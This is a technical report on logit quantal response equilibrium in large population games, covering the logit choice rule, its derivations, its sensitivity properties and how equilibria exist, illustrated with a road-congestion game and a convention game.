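# Logit quantal response equilibrium in large population games

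## Games played by large populations

Logit quantal response equilibrium models how a large population divides itself among a few options when the value of each option depends on what everyone does and people do not always pick the best one. A standard example is drivers choosing between two roads. Each driver wants the faster road, and the speed of each road depends on how many drivers take it. Some drivers still take the slower road out of habit, because they misjudged the traffic, or because they like the view. Economists use the model to predict how many drivers will take each road.

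The model combines a *population game* with the *logit choice rule*. In the game, very many people each choose one of a few actions, and an action's payoff depends only on how many others choose it. Under the logit choice rule, actions with higher payoffs attract more people but never everyone, and the rationality parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0, people choose each action with equal probability. In the limit as λ goes to infinity, they all choose whatever has the highest payoff.

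### States and payoffs

*Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2009) lists five traits of population games. There are many players, and each is small enough that one player's choice has little or no effect on anyone else's payoff. Players fall into a finite number of groups, and the members of a group have the same options and the same payoffs. Interaction is anonymous, so a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action, not on who they are. Payoffs are also continuous, so a tiny change in what players do causes only a tiny change in the payoff of each action. Highway traffic fits this description, as do some markets, conflicts between animals and the routing of data across the internet. A dinner party does not fit, because guests care who else comes. A scheme that pays a bonus once half the population has signed up does not fit either, because the payoff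 jumps at that point.

In a game with a single group, the actions are numbered 1 to *n*. The *population state* x lists the share of the population choosing each action, so its entries are all zero or more and add up to 1. If half the population chooses action 1, three tenths choose action 2 and the rest choose action 3, the state is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The payoff of action *i* in state x is F_i(x). Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, identifies the game with this payoff function, so defining the game requires no other information about the population.

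In many population games, people meet at random in pairs. If someone who takes action *i* earns A_ij on meeting someone who takes action *j*, the average payoff of action *i* is the sum of A_ij · x_j over all actions *j*, because x_j is the chance of meeting a person who takes action *j*. These payoffs are linear in the state. Sandholm notes that theorists study these games far more than any others, largely because they are simple, but that some applications need nonlinear payoffs, such as traffic, where the delay on a road hardly changes until the road is nearly full and then rises fast.

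When there are only two actions, one number describes the state. If a share x takes action 1, a share 1 − x takes action 2, and x can stand for the whole state. The *payoff advantage* of action 1 is

g(x) = F_1(x) − F_2(x).

A person choosing between the two actions needs to know only g(x), since adding the same amount to both payoffs doesn't change how they compare.

### The road game and the convention game

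Two small games serve as running examples. In the *road game*, road 1 is the quicker route when it is empty but slows down as it fills, and road 2 is a wide detour that never gets congested. Let road 1 pay 1.2 − x when a share x of drivers takes it, and let road 2 pay 0.5 whatever happens. The payoff advantage of road 1 is

g(x) = 0.7 − x.

If one unit of payoff is worth ten minutes, road 1 is seven minutes faster than the detour when empty and three minutes slower when every driver takes it. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, begin with an example that has the same structure. A congested location gives a payoff of V − p, where p is the chance that the other player goes there too, and an uncongested one gives 0.5. Setting V to 1.2 gives the numbers of the road game.

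In the *convention game* people choose between two standards that do not work together, such as two messaging apps. Each standard pays the share of people using it. Standard 1 pays x, standard 2 pays 1 − x, and so

g(x) = 2x − 1.

The same payoffs arise if people meet in random pairs and each person gets 1 when both use the same standard and 0 otherwise. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, analyse a slightly more general version in which the payoff from the second standard is γ times the share of people using it, so one standard can be better than the other. The convention game is the case γ = 1.

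### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A *best response* to a population state is an action whose payoff in that state is at least as high as that of every other action. With two actions, action 1 is the best response when g(x) is positive, action 2 is the best response when g(x) is negative, and both are best responses when g(x) is zero.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a population state in which every action in use has at least as high a payoff as any other action, so nobody can gain by switching. With two actions, a state in which both are in use is a Nash equilibrium only if g(x) = 0. The state x = 0, where everyone takes action 2, is an equilibrium if g(0) ≤ 0, and x = 1 is an equilibrium if g(1) ≥ 0.

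In the road game, g(0) = 0.7, so a driver would gain by switching to road 1 if everyone took the detour. A driver would also gain by leaving road 1 if everyone took it, since g(1) = −0.3. That leaves x = 0.7, where both roads have a payoff of 0.5, as the only Nash equilibrium. The convention game has three equilibria. If everyone uses standard 2, standard 1 has a payoff of 0 and nobody gains by switching to it, so x = 0 is an equilibrium, and x = 1 is one for the same reason. The third is x = 1/2, where the two standards have equal payoffs.

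Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The general proof uses a fixed-point theorem, but the two-action case needs only a sketch of g. If neither x = 0 nor x = 1 is an equilibrium, g is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1. Since payoffs are continuous, g must equal zero at some x in between, and that x is an equilibrium.

Nash equilibrium is usually justified by assuming that players fully understand the game and correctly anticipate what the others will do. Sandholm calls these assumptions overly demanding in many applications, particularly those with many participants. In the road game, every driver is indifferent between the roads at x = 0.7, so no driver has a reason of their own to be among the 70 percent rather than the 30. If x falls to 0.69, road 1 becomes better by 0.01, which is six seconds on the scale above. If all drivers followed the best-response rule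 exactly, they would all want to take road 1 to save six seconds. Real commuters do not react like that, and the logit choice rule replaces this all-or-nothing reaction with a gradual one.

### Why one person takes the state as given

The definitions above assume that people respond to the population state as if their own choices did not affect it. Strictly, each person's choice does affect the state, because each person is part of it. A driver who moves to road 1 makes it slightly more crowded, and a careful driver would allow for that.

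A driver's own effect on the payoffs matters less as the number of drivers grows. With ten drivers, the road game has two equilibrium splits, with either six or seven drivers on road 1. If seven are on road 1, both roads pay 0.5 and nobody gains by moving, since a driver who left the detour would be the eighth on road 1 and earn only 0.4. If six are on road 1, it pays 0.6, but a seventh driver would lower that to 0.5 and gain nothing. With 10,000 drivers, the equilibria have 6,999 or 7,000 on road 1, and one driver's move changes that road's payoff by 0.0001. At that size it is harmless to ignore a driver's own effect and speak of a single equilibrium with a share of 0.7 on road 1.

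Theorists treat the population as a continuum with total mass 1, in which a single person has no weight. Sandholm considers this appropriate when each person's choice has little effect on others' payoffs or, more generally, when people ignore such effects in deciding what to do, so even a group of a few hundred may behave like a continuum if its members ignore their own contribution to the traffic.

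In a large population, everyone also faces nearly the same situation. Each person sees the choices of everyone but themselves, so two people can see slightly different distributions. In a convention game with 10,000 people split evenly between two standards, a user of standard 1 sees 4,999 others using standard 1, while a user of standard 2 sees 5,000. Blume (1993) makes the general point in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* that when the population is large enough, any two players' beliefs are very close, whatever the others are doing.

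His argument depends on each person interacting with the whole population. When players sit on a grid and interact only with their neighbours, as in most of the same paper, one player's neighbours may all use standard 1 while the neighbours of a player further away all use standard 2. Different choices can then persist in different places. A population game has no locations, so a single state x describes what every player faces.

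When people in a large population choose partly at random, the share choosing an action is close to the probability that each person chooses it. If 10,000 drivers each take road 1 with probability 0.6, independently of one another, about 6,000 will take it, with a standard deviation of 49, or about half a percentage point of the population. With a continuum of drivers, the share is exactly 0.6. A rule for the probabilities of individual choices can therefore also serve as a rule for population shares.

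### Negative and positive feedback

In the road game, the payoff advantage of road 1 falls as more drivers take it, so g slopes downwards. This is called *negative feedback*. The convention game has *positive feedback*, since the advantage of a standard rises with the number of its users and g slopes upwards. If another 1% of the population moves to action 1, its advantage falls by 0.01 in the road game and rises by 0.02 in the convention game.

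In a *congestion game*, each action uses certain facilities, such as the links of a highway network, and the cost of a facility depends on how many people use it. Sandholm points out that costs rise with use in models of highway traffic but fall with use when consumers choose a technology.

The slope of g matters as well as the point where it crosses zero, as a comparison of the convention game with Hawk-Dove shows. Biologists use Hawk-Dove to model animals contesting a resource. In Sandholm's version, a hawk earns 2 against a dove and −1 against another hawk, while a dove earns 1 against another dove and 0 against a hawk. If a share x plays hawk, hawks average 2(1 − x) − x and doves average 1 − x, so the advantage of hawk is 1 − 2x, which is the advantage in the convention game with the sign reversed. Both advantages are zero at x = 1/2. In Hawk-Dove the rarer action earns more at any other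 split, so the even split is the only Nash equilibrium, whereas in the convention game the more common action earns more.

Some games have feedback of both kinds. A restaurant may be more appealing with a few other diners in it and less appealing when it is packed, in which case g rises at first and then falls. If g does not depend on x, there is no feedback, and the population game is a collection of separate decisions. This case is a useful baseline for the logit rule, because the effect of λ on the population is then its effect on each person taken alone. With feedback, when a higher λ moves people towards the better action, their movement also changes how much better that action is.

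### Where the model came from

The idea that an equilibrium describes the state of a population is as old as Nash equilibrium. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, quotes a passage from John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis where Nash supposes that a large population of participants fills each position in the game. The participants need not understand the whole game, but they learn from experience how well each action does, and their average behaviour settles into an equilibrium. Nash added that "we can only expect some sort of approximate equilibrium", because people's information and their use of it will be imperfect.

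Goeree and colleagues trace the tools for describing imperfect choice to the psychologists L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959, who wanted to explain experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. The answers usually matched the true difference but were somewhat random when the difference was small. In Luce's simplest model, the probability of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities of all the options. The economist Daniel McFadden applied probabilistic choice to economic decisions, including how commuters travel, and replaced intensity with an exponential function of payoff, which gives the logit rule.

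Lawrence Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993) took the same kind of rule from one person choosing alone to a large population of interacting players. The players are arranged on a lattice and respond to their neighbours, so the model is not a population game in the strict sense, but their choices vary randomly while following payoffs that depend on what others choose.

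Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium for games with a handful of players in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). They assumed that players choose on the basis of relative payoffs, with error, and expect the others to do the same. A *quantal response equilibrium* is a set of choice probabilities in which each player's probabilities follow from the others' under this assumption. They proved that one always exists, and that with logit errors it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. They also fitted the model to data from a variety of laboratory experiments. "Quantal" is a statistical term for choices among separate options, and Goeree and colleagues describe the change from Nash's theory as one from best responses to "better responses". To apply the definition to a population game, one reads each choice probability as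 the share of the population making that choice.

### Symbols

The rationality parameter is λ throughout this report, though some authors write it as β. Others use its inverse, the noise level, which is written as η by Sandholm and by Cianfanelli and Como, and as μ by some others.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the population state; with two actions, the share choosing action 1 |
| F_i(x) | the payoff of action *i* in state x |
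| g(x) | the payoff advantage of action 1 over action 2, F_1(x) − F_2(x) |
| λ | the rationality parameter, from 0 (random choice) upwards |
| η or μ | the noise level, equal to 1/λ |

The noise level is 1/λ, so a theorem about low noise applies to high λ, and a noise level of 0.5 means λ = 2.

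## How the logit rule turns payoff differences into choice probabilities

Suppose for now that payoffs do not depend on what other people do, as on two roads whose travel times never change. A person faces *n* actions with payoffs π_1 to π_n, where π stands for a payoff and not for the circle constant. Under the logit choice rule, the person takes action *i* with probability

p_i = exp(λπ_i) / [exp(λπ_1) + … + exp(λπ_n)].

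Every exponential is positive, so every action has some chance of being chosen, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a large population, p_i is also the share of people taking action *i*. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) lists "softmax", "Boltzmann distribution" and "Gibbs map" among the formula's many names.

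Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(p_i / p_j) = λ(π_i − π_j).

The ratio p_i/p_j is the *odds* of action *i* against action *j*. Each extra unit of payoff difference multiplies the odds by e^λ. With two actions and a payoff advantage g for action 1, the formula reduces to p_1 = 1/(1 + exp(−λg)), an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at g = 0. For a payoff gap of 1, it gives these values:

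| λ | Odds of the better action | Share taking the better action | Share taking the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

In the road game a payoff unit was worth ten minutes, so the table describes drivers choosing between two roads whose travel times differ by ten minutes. At λ = 2, about 12% of them take the slower road. If the travel times differ by only six seconds, that share rises to 49.5%.

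### Deriving the rule from random disturbances

Economists usually derive the formula from a *random utility model*. A person's perceived payoff from action *i* is U_i = π_i + ε_i, where ε_i is a random disturbance, and the person takes the action with the highest perceived payoff. The disturbances are independent draws from a *Gumbel distribution*, also called an extreme-value distribution:

Pr(ε_i ≤ c) = exp(−exp(−λc − γ)).

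The constant γ ≈ 0.577 makes the mean disturbance zero. The standard deviation is about 1.28/λ, so disturbances are smaller when λ is higher. At λ = 2, the standard deviation is 0.64, or about six minutes in the road game.

To find the probability that action *i* comes out on top, let a_i = exp(λπ_i − γ) and let A be the sum of all the a_j. The probability that U_i is at most *u* is then exp(−a_i e^(−λu)), and the density of U_i at *u* is λa_i e^(−λu) exp(−a_i e^(−λu)). Because the disturbances are independent, the chance that all the other perceived payoffs lie below *u* is the product of their separate chances, exp(−(A − a_i) e^(−λu)). Multiplying this by the density of U_i gives

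λa_i e^(−λu) exp(−A e^(−λu)).

This expression is a_i/A times the density of another Gumbel variable. Because any density integrates to 1, integrating over all values of *u* leaves a_i/A. The factor e^(−γ) cancels, which gives the logit formula.

The same calculation gives the distribution of the highest perceived payoff. It is also Gumbel, with mean

(1/λ) ln[exp(λπ_1) + … + exp(λπ_n)],

a quantity known as the *log-sum*. Teaching notes from EPFL, a university in Lausanne, use this fact for a shorter derivation. They merge all the actions other than *i* into one composite action whose payoff is the log-sum of its members, so that a choice among many actions becomes a choice between two.

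This derivation assumes that people always choose what looks best to them, so all the randomness comes from the difference between π_i and the payoff they perceive. That difference may be an error, as when a driver misjudges the traffic. It may also reflect real considerations that the analyst does not observe, such as a driver's liking for the view. Goeree and colleagues call this second interpretation the more common one in economics. The formula is the same under both, but a driver who takes the slower road has made a mistake only if the difference is an error.

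The derivation also assumes that the disturbances are independent across actions, follow the same distribution for each action, and do not grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues show why the shared distribution matters with an example of two actions that pay 1 and 2. The better action has no disturbance, while the worse one has a disturbance of +2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise, which averages zero. A person who chooses the action with the higher perceived payoff then takes the worse action 90% of the time. If both disturbances were independent draws from one distribution, that person would choose the worse action at most half the time.

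The Gumbel distribution is used partly for convenience. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, offers one motivation from the statistics of extremes. If a person values an option by the best case among very many possibilities, the distribution of that value approaches one of a few standard shapes, including the Gumbel. He adds that most of the others give no closed formula for the choice probabilities.

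### Deriving the rule from entropy

The same formula follows from a model with no random disturbances. Here a person chooses the probabilities q_1 to q_n directly, so as to maximise

q_1π_1 + … + q_nπ_n + (1/λ)H(q), where H(q) = −(q_1 ln q_1 + … + q_n ln q_n).

The first part is the average payoff. H is the *entropy* of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. It is zero when the person takes one action for certain and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when all *n* actions are equally likely.

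Suppose the person shifts a tiny amount of probability from action *j* to action *i*. The average payoff changes at the rate π_i − π_j, and entropy changes at the rate ln q_j − ln q_i. At the maximum the two effects offset each other, so

π_i − π_j = (1/λ)(ln q_i − ln q_j),

which is the log-odds form of the logit rule. No probability can be zero at the maximum, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, also state that the logit probabilities are the only maximiser and that the maximum value is the log-sum.

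When two actions have payoffs of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the logit rule chooses them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. These probabilities maximize the sum of expected payoff and entropy, which is 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313. The sum is 1.000 for always choosing the better action, which has no entropy, and 0.500 + 0.693 = 1.193 for an even split.

In this version people randomise on purpose, perhaps because they like variety or because avoiding every slip takes effort. Designers of programs that learn by trial and error add an entropy bonus so that the programs keep exploring. None of these reasons favours entropy over other measures of spread. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, starts instead from people who do not know the payoffs and can put effort into studying them before choosing. Their best strategy is a generalised logit rule in which the probabilities depend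 on prior beliefs about the actions as well as on the true payoffs.

The Gumbel and entropy derivations give identical probabilities for every set of payoffs, so we cannot tell from choice data alone which describes people better. More generally, Hofbauer and Sandholm prove in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (2002) that, under mild smoothness conditions, any random utility model has an equivalent version in which people maximise average payoff minus a cost that depends on their choice probabilities. The converse is false, because with four or more actions, a cost of −(ln q_1 + … + ln q_n) produces choice probabilities that no random disturbance can generate.

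### How the probabilities respond to payoffs

The logarithm of the logit formula is ln p_i = λπ_i − ln[exp(λπ_1) + … + exp(λπ_n)]. When π_j rises by a small amount, the last term grows at the rate λp_j. Hence

∂p_i/∂π_j = λp_i(1{i=j} − p_j),

where 1{i=j} equals 1 if *i* and *j* are the same action and 0 otherwise. An action's probability responds to its own payoff at the rate λp_i(1 − p_i) and to the payoff of another action at the rate −λp_ip_j. The cross effects are symmetric, so a small rise in the payoff of action 2 takes as much from action 1 as the same rise in the payoff of action 1 would take from action 2. A better action 2 also reduces all the other probabilities by the same percentage.

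With two actions, the share choosing action 1 rises with its payoff advantage at the rate λp_1(1 − p_1), which peaks at λ/4 when the population is evenly split. For example, drivers may choose between two roads, with payoffs measured in units of ten minutes of travel time. If λ = 2 and the drivers are evenly split, speeding up one road by a minute moves about 5% of them onto it. If that road is already ten minutes faster, another minute moves only about 2%, since few drivers are close to indifferent.

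A similar limit holds for any number of actions. If the payoffs change and the largest change exceeds the smallest by *s*, a bound that Akbaş and colleagues prove implies that the net share of the population that switches actions is at most λs/4. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, instead measures the changes by their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The vector of probability changes is at most λ/2 times as long as the vector of payoff changes, and Wang shows that no smaller factor works. Gao and Pavel had earlier proved a limit of λ.

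### How the probabilities respond to λ

Differentiating ln p_i with respect to λ instead gives

∂p_i/∂λ = p_i(π_i − π̄),

where π̄ is the average payoff across the population. An action gains share as λ rises if it pays more than average and loses share if it pays less. Gao and Pavel point out that the matrix of logit sensitivities also appears in the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, where a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. At fixed payoffs, then, raising λ changes the shares just as the passage of time does in that equation.

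The average payoff always rises with λ, at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across the population. But the share of a single action need not move in one direction. Suppose three actions pay 3, 2.5 and 0:

| λ | Share of the action paying 3 | Share of the action paying 2.5 | Share of the action paying 0 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.83 |
| 0.54 | 0.509 | 0.389 | 0.102 | 2.50 |
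| 1 | 0.604 | 0.366 | 0.030 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.002 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 2.96 |

At λ = 0 the middling action pays more than the average of 1.83, so it gains share at first, mostly from people who leave the worst action. Its share peaks when the average reaches 2.5, at e^(3λ) = 5, or λ ≈ 0.54. After that it pays less than average and loses people to the best action, and its share falls toward zero. The same share can therefore occur at two values of λ, such as 36.6% at both λ ≈ 0.18 and λ = 1, so an analyst who estimates λ needs to look at the other shares too.

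### The limits and the cost of noise

As λ falls to zero, every exponential tends to 1 and every probability tends to 1/*n*. Dividing the top and bottom of the logit formula by the exponential for the best action turns each term into exp(−λd), where *d* is the amount by which that action's payoff falls short of the best. As λ goes to infinity, these terms vanish for inferior actions and stay at 1 for the best ones. If *m* actions tie for best, each gets a probability of 1/*m*. This equal split comes from the logit rule, since any split among the tied actions would be a best response.

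Choice probabilities approach the limit slowly when payoffs are close. For people to take the better of two actions 99% of the time, λ must be about 4.6 divided by the payoff gap. In the road game, λ must be about 4.6 for a gap of ten minutes and about 460 for a gap of six seconds.

A slow approach does little harm, because confusing two nearly equal actions costs little. The entropy derivation leads to a general bound on the cost. The logit probabilities maximise average payoff plus H/λ, so they score at least as well as taking the best action for certain. That option scores the best payoff, π_max, since its entropy is zero. Hence π̄ + H/λ ≥ π_max. Entropy is never more than ln *n*, and so

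π_max − π̄ ≤ (ln *n*)/λ.

With three actions and λ = 2, the average payoff is at most 0.55 below the highest payoff. In the table above, the shortfall is 0.14.

The bound is loose when there are few actions. With two actions, the shortfall never exceeds 0.28/λ, while the bound is 0.69/λ. The shortfall is largest when the payoff gap is about 1.28/λ, because with a smaller gap each mistake loses less payoff, and with a larger gap mistakes are rarer. With 1,000 actions, the shortfall can reach 4.4/λ against a bound of 6.9/λ, because the small probabilities of choosing each worse action add up.

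The average loss from choosing the worse action is largest when the payoff gap is moderate, so improving a bad action can lower the average payoff. If two actions have payoffs of 2 and 0 and λ = 2, the average payoff is 1.96. If the worse action's payoff rises to 1, more people choose it and the average falls to 1.88. With *n* actions, the average payoff changes at the rate p_k[1 + λ(π_k − π̄)] as the payoff of action *k* rises. This rate is negative if action *k*'s payoff is more than 1/λ below average. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) contains a proof that the size of this rate never exceeds 1 + ln *n* for any λ.

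### Constants and units

Adding a constant *c* to every payoff multiplies every exponential by e^(λc). This factor cancels, so choice probabilities depend only on the differences between payoffs. The rule therefore assumes that people ignore the overall level of payoffs. For example, a driver who follows it responds to a ten-minute difference in travel time the same way on a half-hour trip as on a five-hour one.

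Multiplying every payoff by *k* has the same effect as multiplying λ by *k*, so the value of λ depends on the units of payoff. In the road game, where one unit is ten minutes, a λ of 2 is equivalent to a λ of 0.2 with payoffs in minutes. If the payoffs double and λ stays the same, the odds of choosing the better action are squared.

In Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*, the payoffs are unknown and depend on weights on features such as price and travel time. Choice data then determine only the product of λ and the weights, so analysts usually set λ to 1. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can estimate λ itself, but estimates based on dollars and points can be compared only after converting the units.

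### Duplicate actions

The odds between two actions depend only on the payoffs of those two actions, so adding a third does not change the odds. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. According to lecture notes by Rodríguez, Luce derived his choice rule in 1959 by requiring it. Because of this property, an analyst who knows the probabilities for a full set of actions can rescale them to get the probabilities for any smaller set.

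In the standard counterexample, commuters can drive or take a blue bus, and the two options have equal payoffs, so half the commuters choose each. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical apart from its colour. The logit rule now assigns a third of commuters to each option, so the bus share rises from one half to two thirds. One would expect the red bus to attract riders from the blue bus and leave the share of drivers unchanged. Betancourt notes that the same error occurs when the red bus is removed, because the logit rule sends some of its riders to their cars instead of to the identical blue bus.

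In general, *k* copies of an action have the same total share as one action with (ln *k*)/λ added to its payoff. At λ = 2, adding a second copy of a road has the same effect as raising its payoff by 0.35, or three and a half minutes, even though no driver's trip gets shorter. In the Gumbel derivation, this happens because each copy has its own independent disturbance, so two copies have two chances of looking attractive. In the entropy derivation, it happens because dividing the same riders between buses of two colours counts as extra variety.

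Dividing an action into two labels changes the choice shares, so anyone who sets up a population game has to decide whether to list copies of an action separately. Sometimes a higher total share for the copies is realistic, as in Betancourt's example of an extra bus that shortens waiting times or adds seats. When the copies are identical, the modeller can list them as one action.

Another remedy is to let similar actions share some of their noise. In the *nested logit* model, commuters in effect choose between car and bus with one parameter, λ, and between the two buses with another, λ_b. With equal payoffs, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^(λ/λ_b)) (Bierlaire, *Nested logit*). If λ_b = λ, this is the ordinary logit share of one third. As λ_b grows, the buses become closer substitutes and the car's share approaches one half. The rational inattention model also avoids the problem, because people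 who must spend attention to learn about their options treat duplicates as a single option.

### Luce's ratio rule and probit

The rule most similar to the logit rule is Luce's ratio rule, which uses payoffs directly instead of their exponentials. Under this rule, people facing payoffs of 2 and 1 choose the better action two thirds of the time. Goeree and colleagues point out that the rule fails when payoffs are negative and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities. For example, adding 10 to both payoffs lowers the probability of the better action from 0.667 to 0.522, although the payoff difference is still 1.

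A more general version raises each payoff to the power λ before taking the ratio. This is the logit rule applied to the logarithms of payoffs, so only the ratios between payoffs affect the choice probabilities. It may suit choices in which people judge payoff differences in percentage terms. However, it cannot be derived from random disturbances added to payoffs or from a cost on probabilities. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that only the logit rule can, among rules that give each action a weight based on its own payoff and divide by the total.

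The *probit* rule follows from the same random utility model with normal instead of Gumbel disturbances. With two actions, the logit and probit curves are almost the same if their slopes match at a payoff gap of zero. For λ = 1 and a gap of 1, the better action gets 73.1% under logit and 73.5% under probit. The rules differ more in how often people make large mistakes. At a gap of 5, about one person in 150 takes the worse action under logit and about one in 1,150 under probit.

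With three or more actions, probit probabilities have no simple formula, so analysts have to compute them numerically, but probit allows disturbances to be correlated across actions. Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed a version with this feature in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* because they considered the independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". If the red and blue buses have the same disturbance, every commuter ranks them equally, and adding the second bus doesn't lead anyone to switch from driving.

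## Equilibrium as a state that reproduces itself

When payoffs are fixed, the logit rule gives the population's shares in one step. In a population game the calculation is circular, because the shares determine the payoffs, the payoffs determine the choice probabilities, and in a large population those probabilities become the shares.

Suppose λ = 2 in the road game and drivers start out evenly split. Road 1 then has a payoff advantage of 0.2, so the logit rule sends 59.9% of drivers there. This reduces the advantage to 0.101, and the rule then sends 55.0%. With fewer drivers on road 1, its advantage rises to 0.150, and the rule sends 57.4%. The swings shrink until the share settles at 56.6%. At that share, road 1 has an advantage of 0.134, and the logit rule again sends 56.6% of drivers there.

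A *logit equilibrium* is a population state with this property. Write F(x) for the list of payoffs in state x and L for the logit choice rule, which turns a list of payoffs multiplied by λ into a list of probabilities. The state x is a logit equilibrium if

x = L(λF(x)).

With two actions, this is the same as

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λg(x),

so the log-odds of action 1 in the population must equal λ times its payoff advantage. The unknown x appears on both sides, and ordinary algebra rarely isolates it. Goeree and colleagues suggest a spreadsheet, with values of x in one column and the logit response to each value in the next, where an equilibrium is a row in which the two agree. For games with two actions and linear payoffs, Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, write the solution as a formula, but it uses a special function that itself needs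 a computer.

Repeated substitution does not always converge. At λ = 10 the road game has an equilibrium at 64.2%, but if all drivers started from an even split and repeatedly reconsidered at the same moment, the share on road 1 would end up swinging between about 5% and nearly 100%. An equilibrium is defined as a state that reproduces itself, whether or not a population would reach it.

Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that the logit equilibria of a game are also the Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which action *i* has the payoff F_i(x) − (1/λ) ln x_i. The extra term acts as a bonus that grows as fewer people take the action. At an equilibrium, the modified payoff is the same for all actions. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, builds on this result and points out that this common value is the log-sum. In the road game, with 56.6% of drivers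 on road 1, that road has a payoff of 0.634 plus a bonus of 0.284, and the detour has a payoff of 0.5 plus a bonus of 0.418, so both total 0.918.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point that the function maps to itself. The set of population states is closed, bounded and convex. It is a line segment when there are two actions and a triangle when there are three. The function that takes x to L(λF(x)) maps every population state to a population state, and it is continuous because payoffs and the logit rule are continuous. It therefore has a fixed point, which is a logit equilibrium. Best responses jump when two payoffs tie, so the corresponding proof for Nash equilibrium needs a stronger theorem.

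With two actions, a graph is enough to show that an equilibrium exists. The logit response is above zero at x = 0 and below one at x = 1, so its curve starts above the 45-degree line, ends below it, and must cross it in between.

A logit equilibrium may not exist if payoffs are discontinuous in the population shares. Suppose action 1 has an advantage of 1 when fewer than half the population take it and a disadvantage of 1 otherwise, perhaps because a subsidy runs out. At λ = 1, the logit response is 73.1% if the share x taking action 1 is below one half and 26.9% if it is not. Each share leads to the other, so neither reproduces itself and the game has no logit equilibrium.

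Brouwer's theorem does not limit the number of fixed points. In the convention game at λ = 3, shares of 7.1%, 50% and 92.9% for standard 1 all reproduce themselves.

### Correct beliefs

People who follow the logit rule choose imprecisely, but they respond to the payoffs that actually arise. Goeree and colleagues require that the probabilities players assign to others' choices equal the probabilities with which others make those choices. Observing one another would then give players no reason to change their beliefs.

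In a population game the requirement is fairly easy to meet, since a driver who knows the usual travel times needs no theory of why other drivers behave as they do. But it does exclude people who overestimate how precisely others choose. Suppose each driver in the road game has λ = 2 but believes that the others are at the Nash equilibrium, with 70% on road 1. Each then expects the roads to be equally good, so half of them take road 1. The belief is wrong by 20 percentage points, and anyone who looked at the traffic would notice. At the logit equilibrium, drivers allow for the imprecision of other drivers.

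When people allow for the noise in each other's choices, play can end up far from Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give the example of the traveler's dilemma, in which two people each name a sum, both receive the lower of the two, and the person who named less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each does better by naming slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium has both naming the lowest sum allowed. For some sizes of bonus, however, the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the highest sums. A little noise in one person's choice makes a high sum less costly for the other, who then tends to name higher sums too.

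### Two readings of the shares

The two derivations of the logit rule suggest two ways to interpret a share of 56.6% on road 1. Either every driver picks road 1 with probability 0.566 each morning, or private disturbances make road 1 the best choice for 56.6% of drivers. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman, 2011) connects the two interpretations through a *representative agent*, a fictitious person whose choice probabilities equal the shares in the population. Someone who faces an anonymous population can treat its behaviour as random choices by this one agent.

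Goeree and colleagues note that when the disturbances are interpreted as private, a quantal response equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information. Almost every driver then strictly prefers one road, whereas in the Nash equilibrium at 70% all drivers are indifferent.

If the disturbances are lasting tastes, the same drivers would take road 1 every day, so observing them over several days could distinguish the two interpretations. Both interpretations assume that everyone has the same λ. Golman shows that if λ differs between people, the population as a whole does not follow a logit rule.

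### Groups of finite size

In a game with only a few players, nobody can take the state as given, because it is still random when they choose. Suppose N players choose between two actions and each takes action 1 with probability *p*. Let d_k be the payoff advantage of action 1 when *k* of the other N − 1 players take it. The number of others taking action 1 follows a binomial distribution, so the average advantage is

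g_N(p) = Σ C(N − 1, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−1−k) d_k,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1 and C(N − 1, k) counts the ways to choose *k* players out of N − 1. The logit equilibrium is a probability *p* that solves ln(p/(1 − p)) = λg_N(p), which is the population condition with g_N in place of g.

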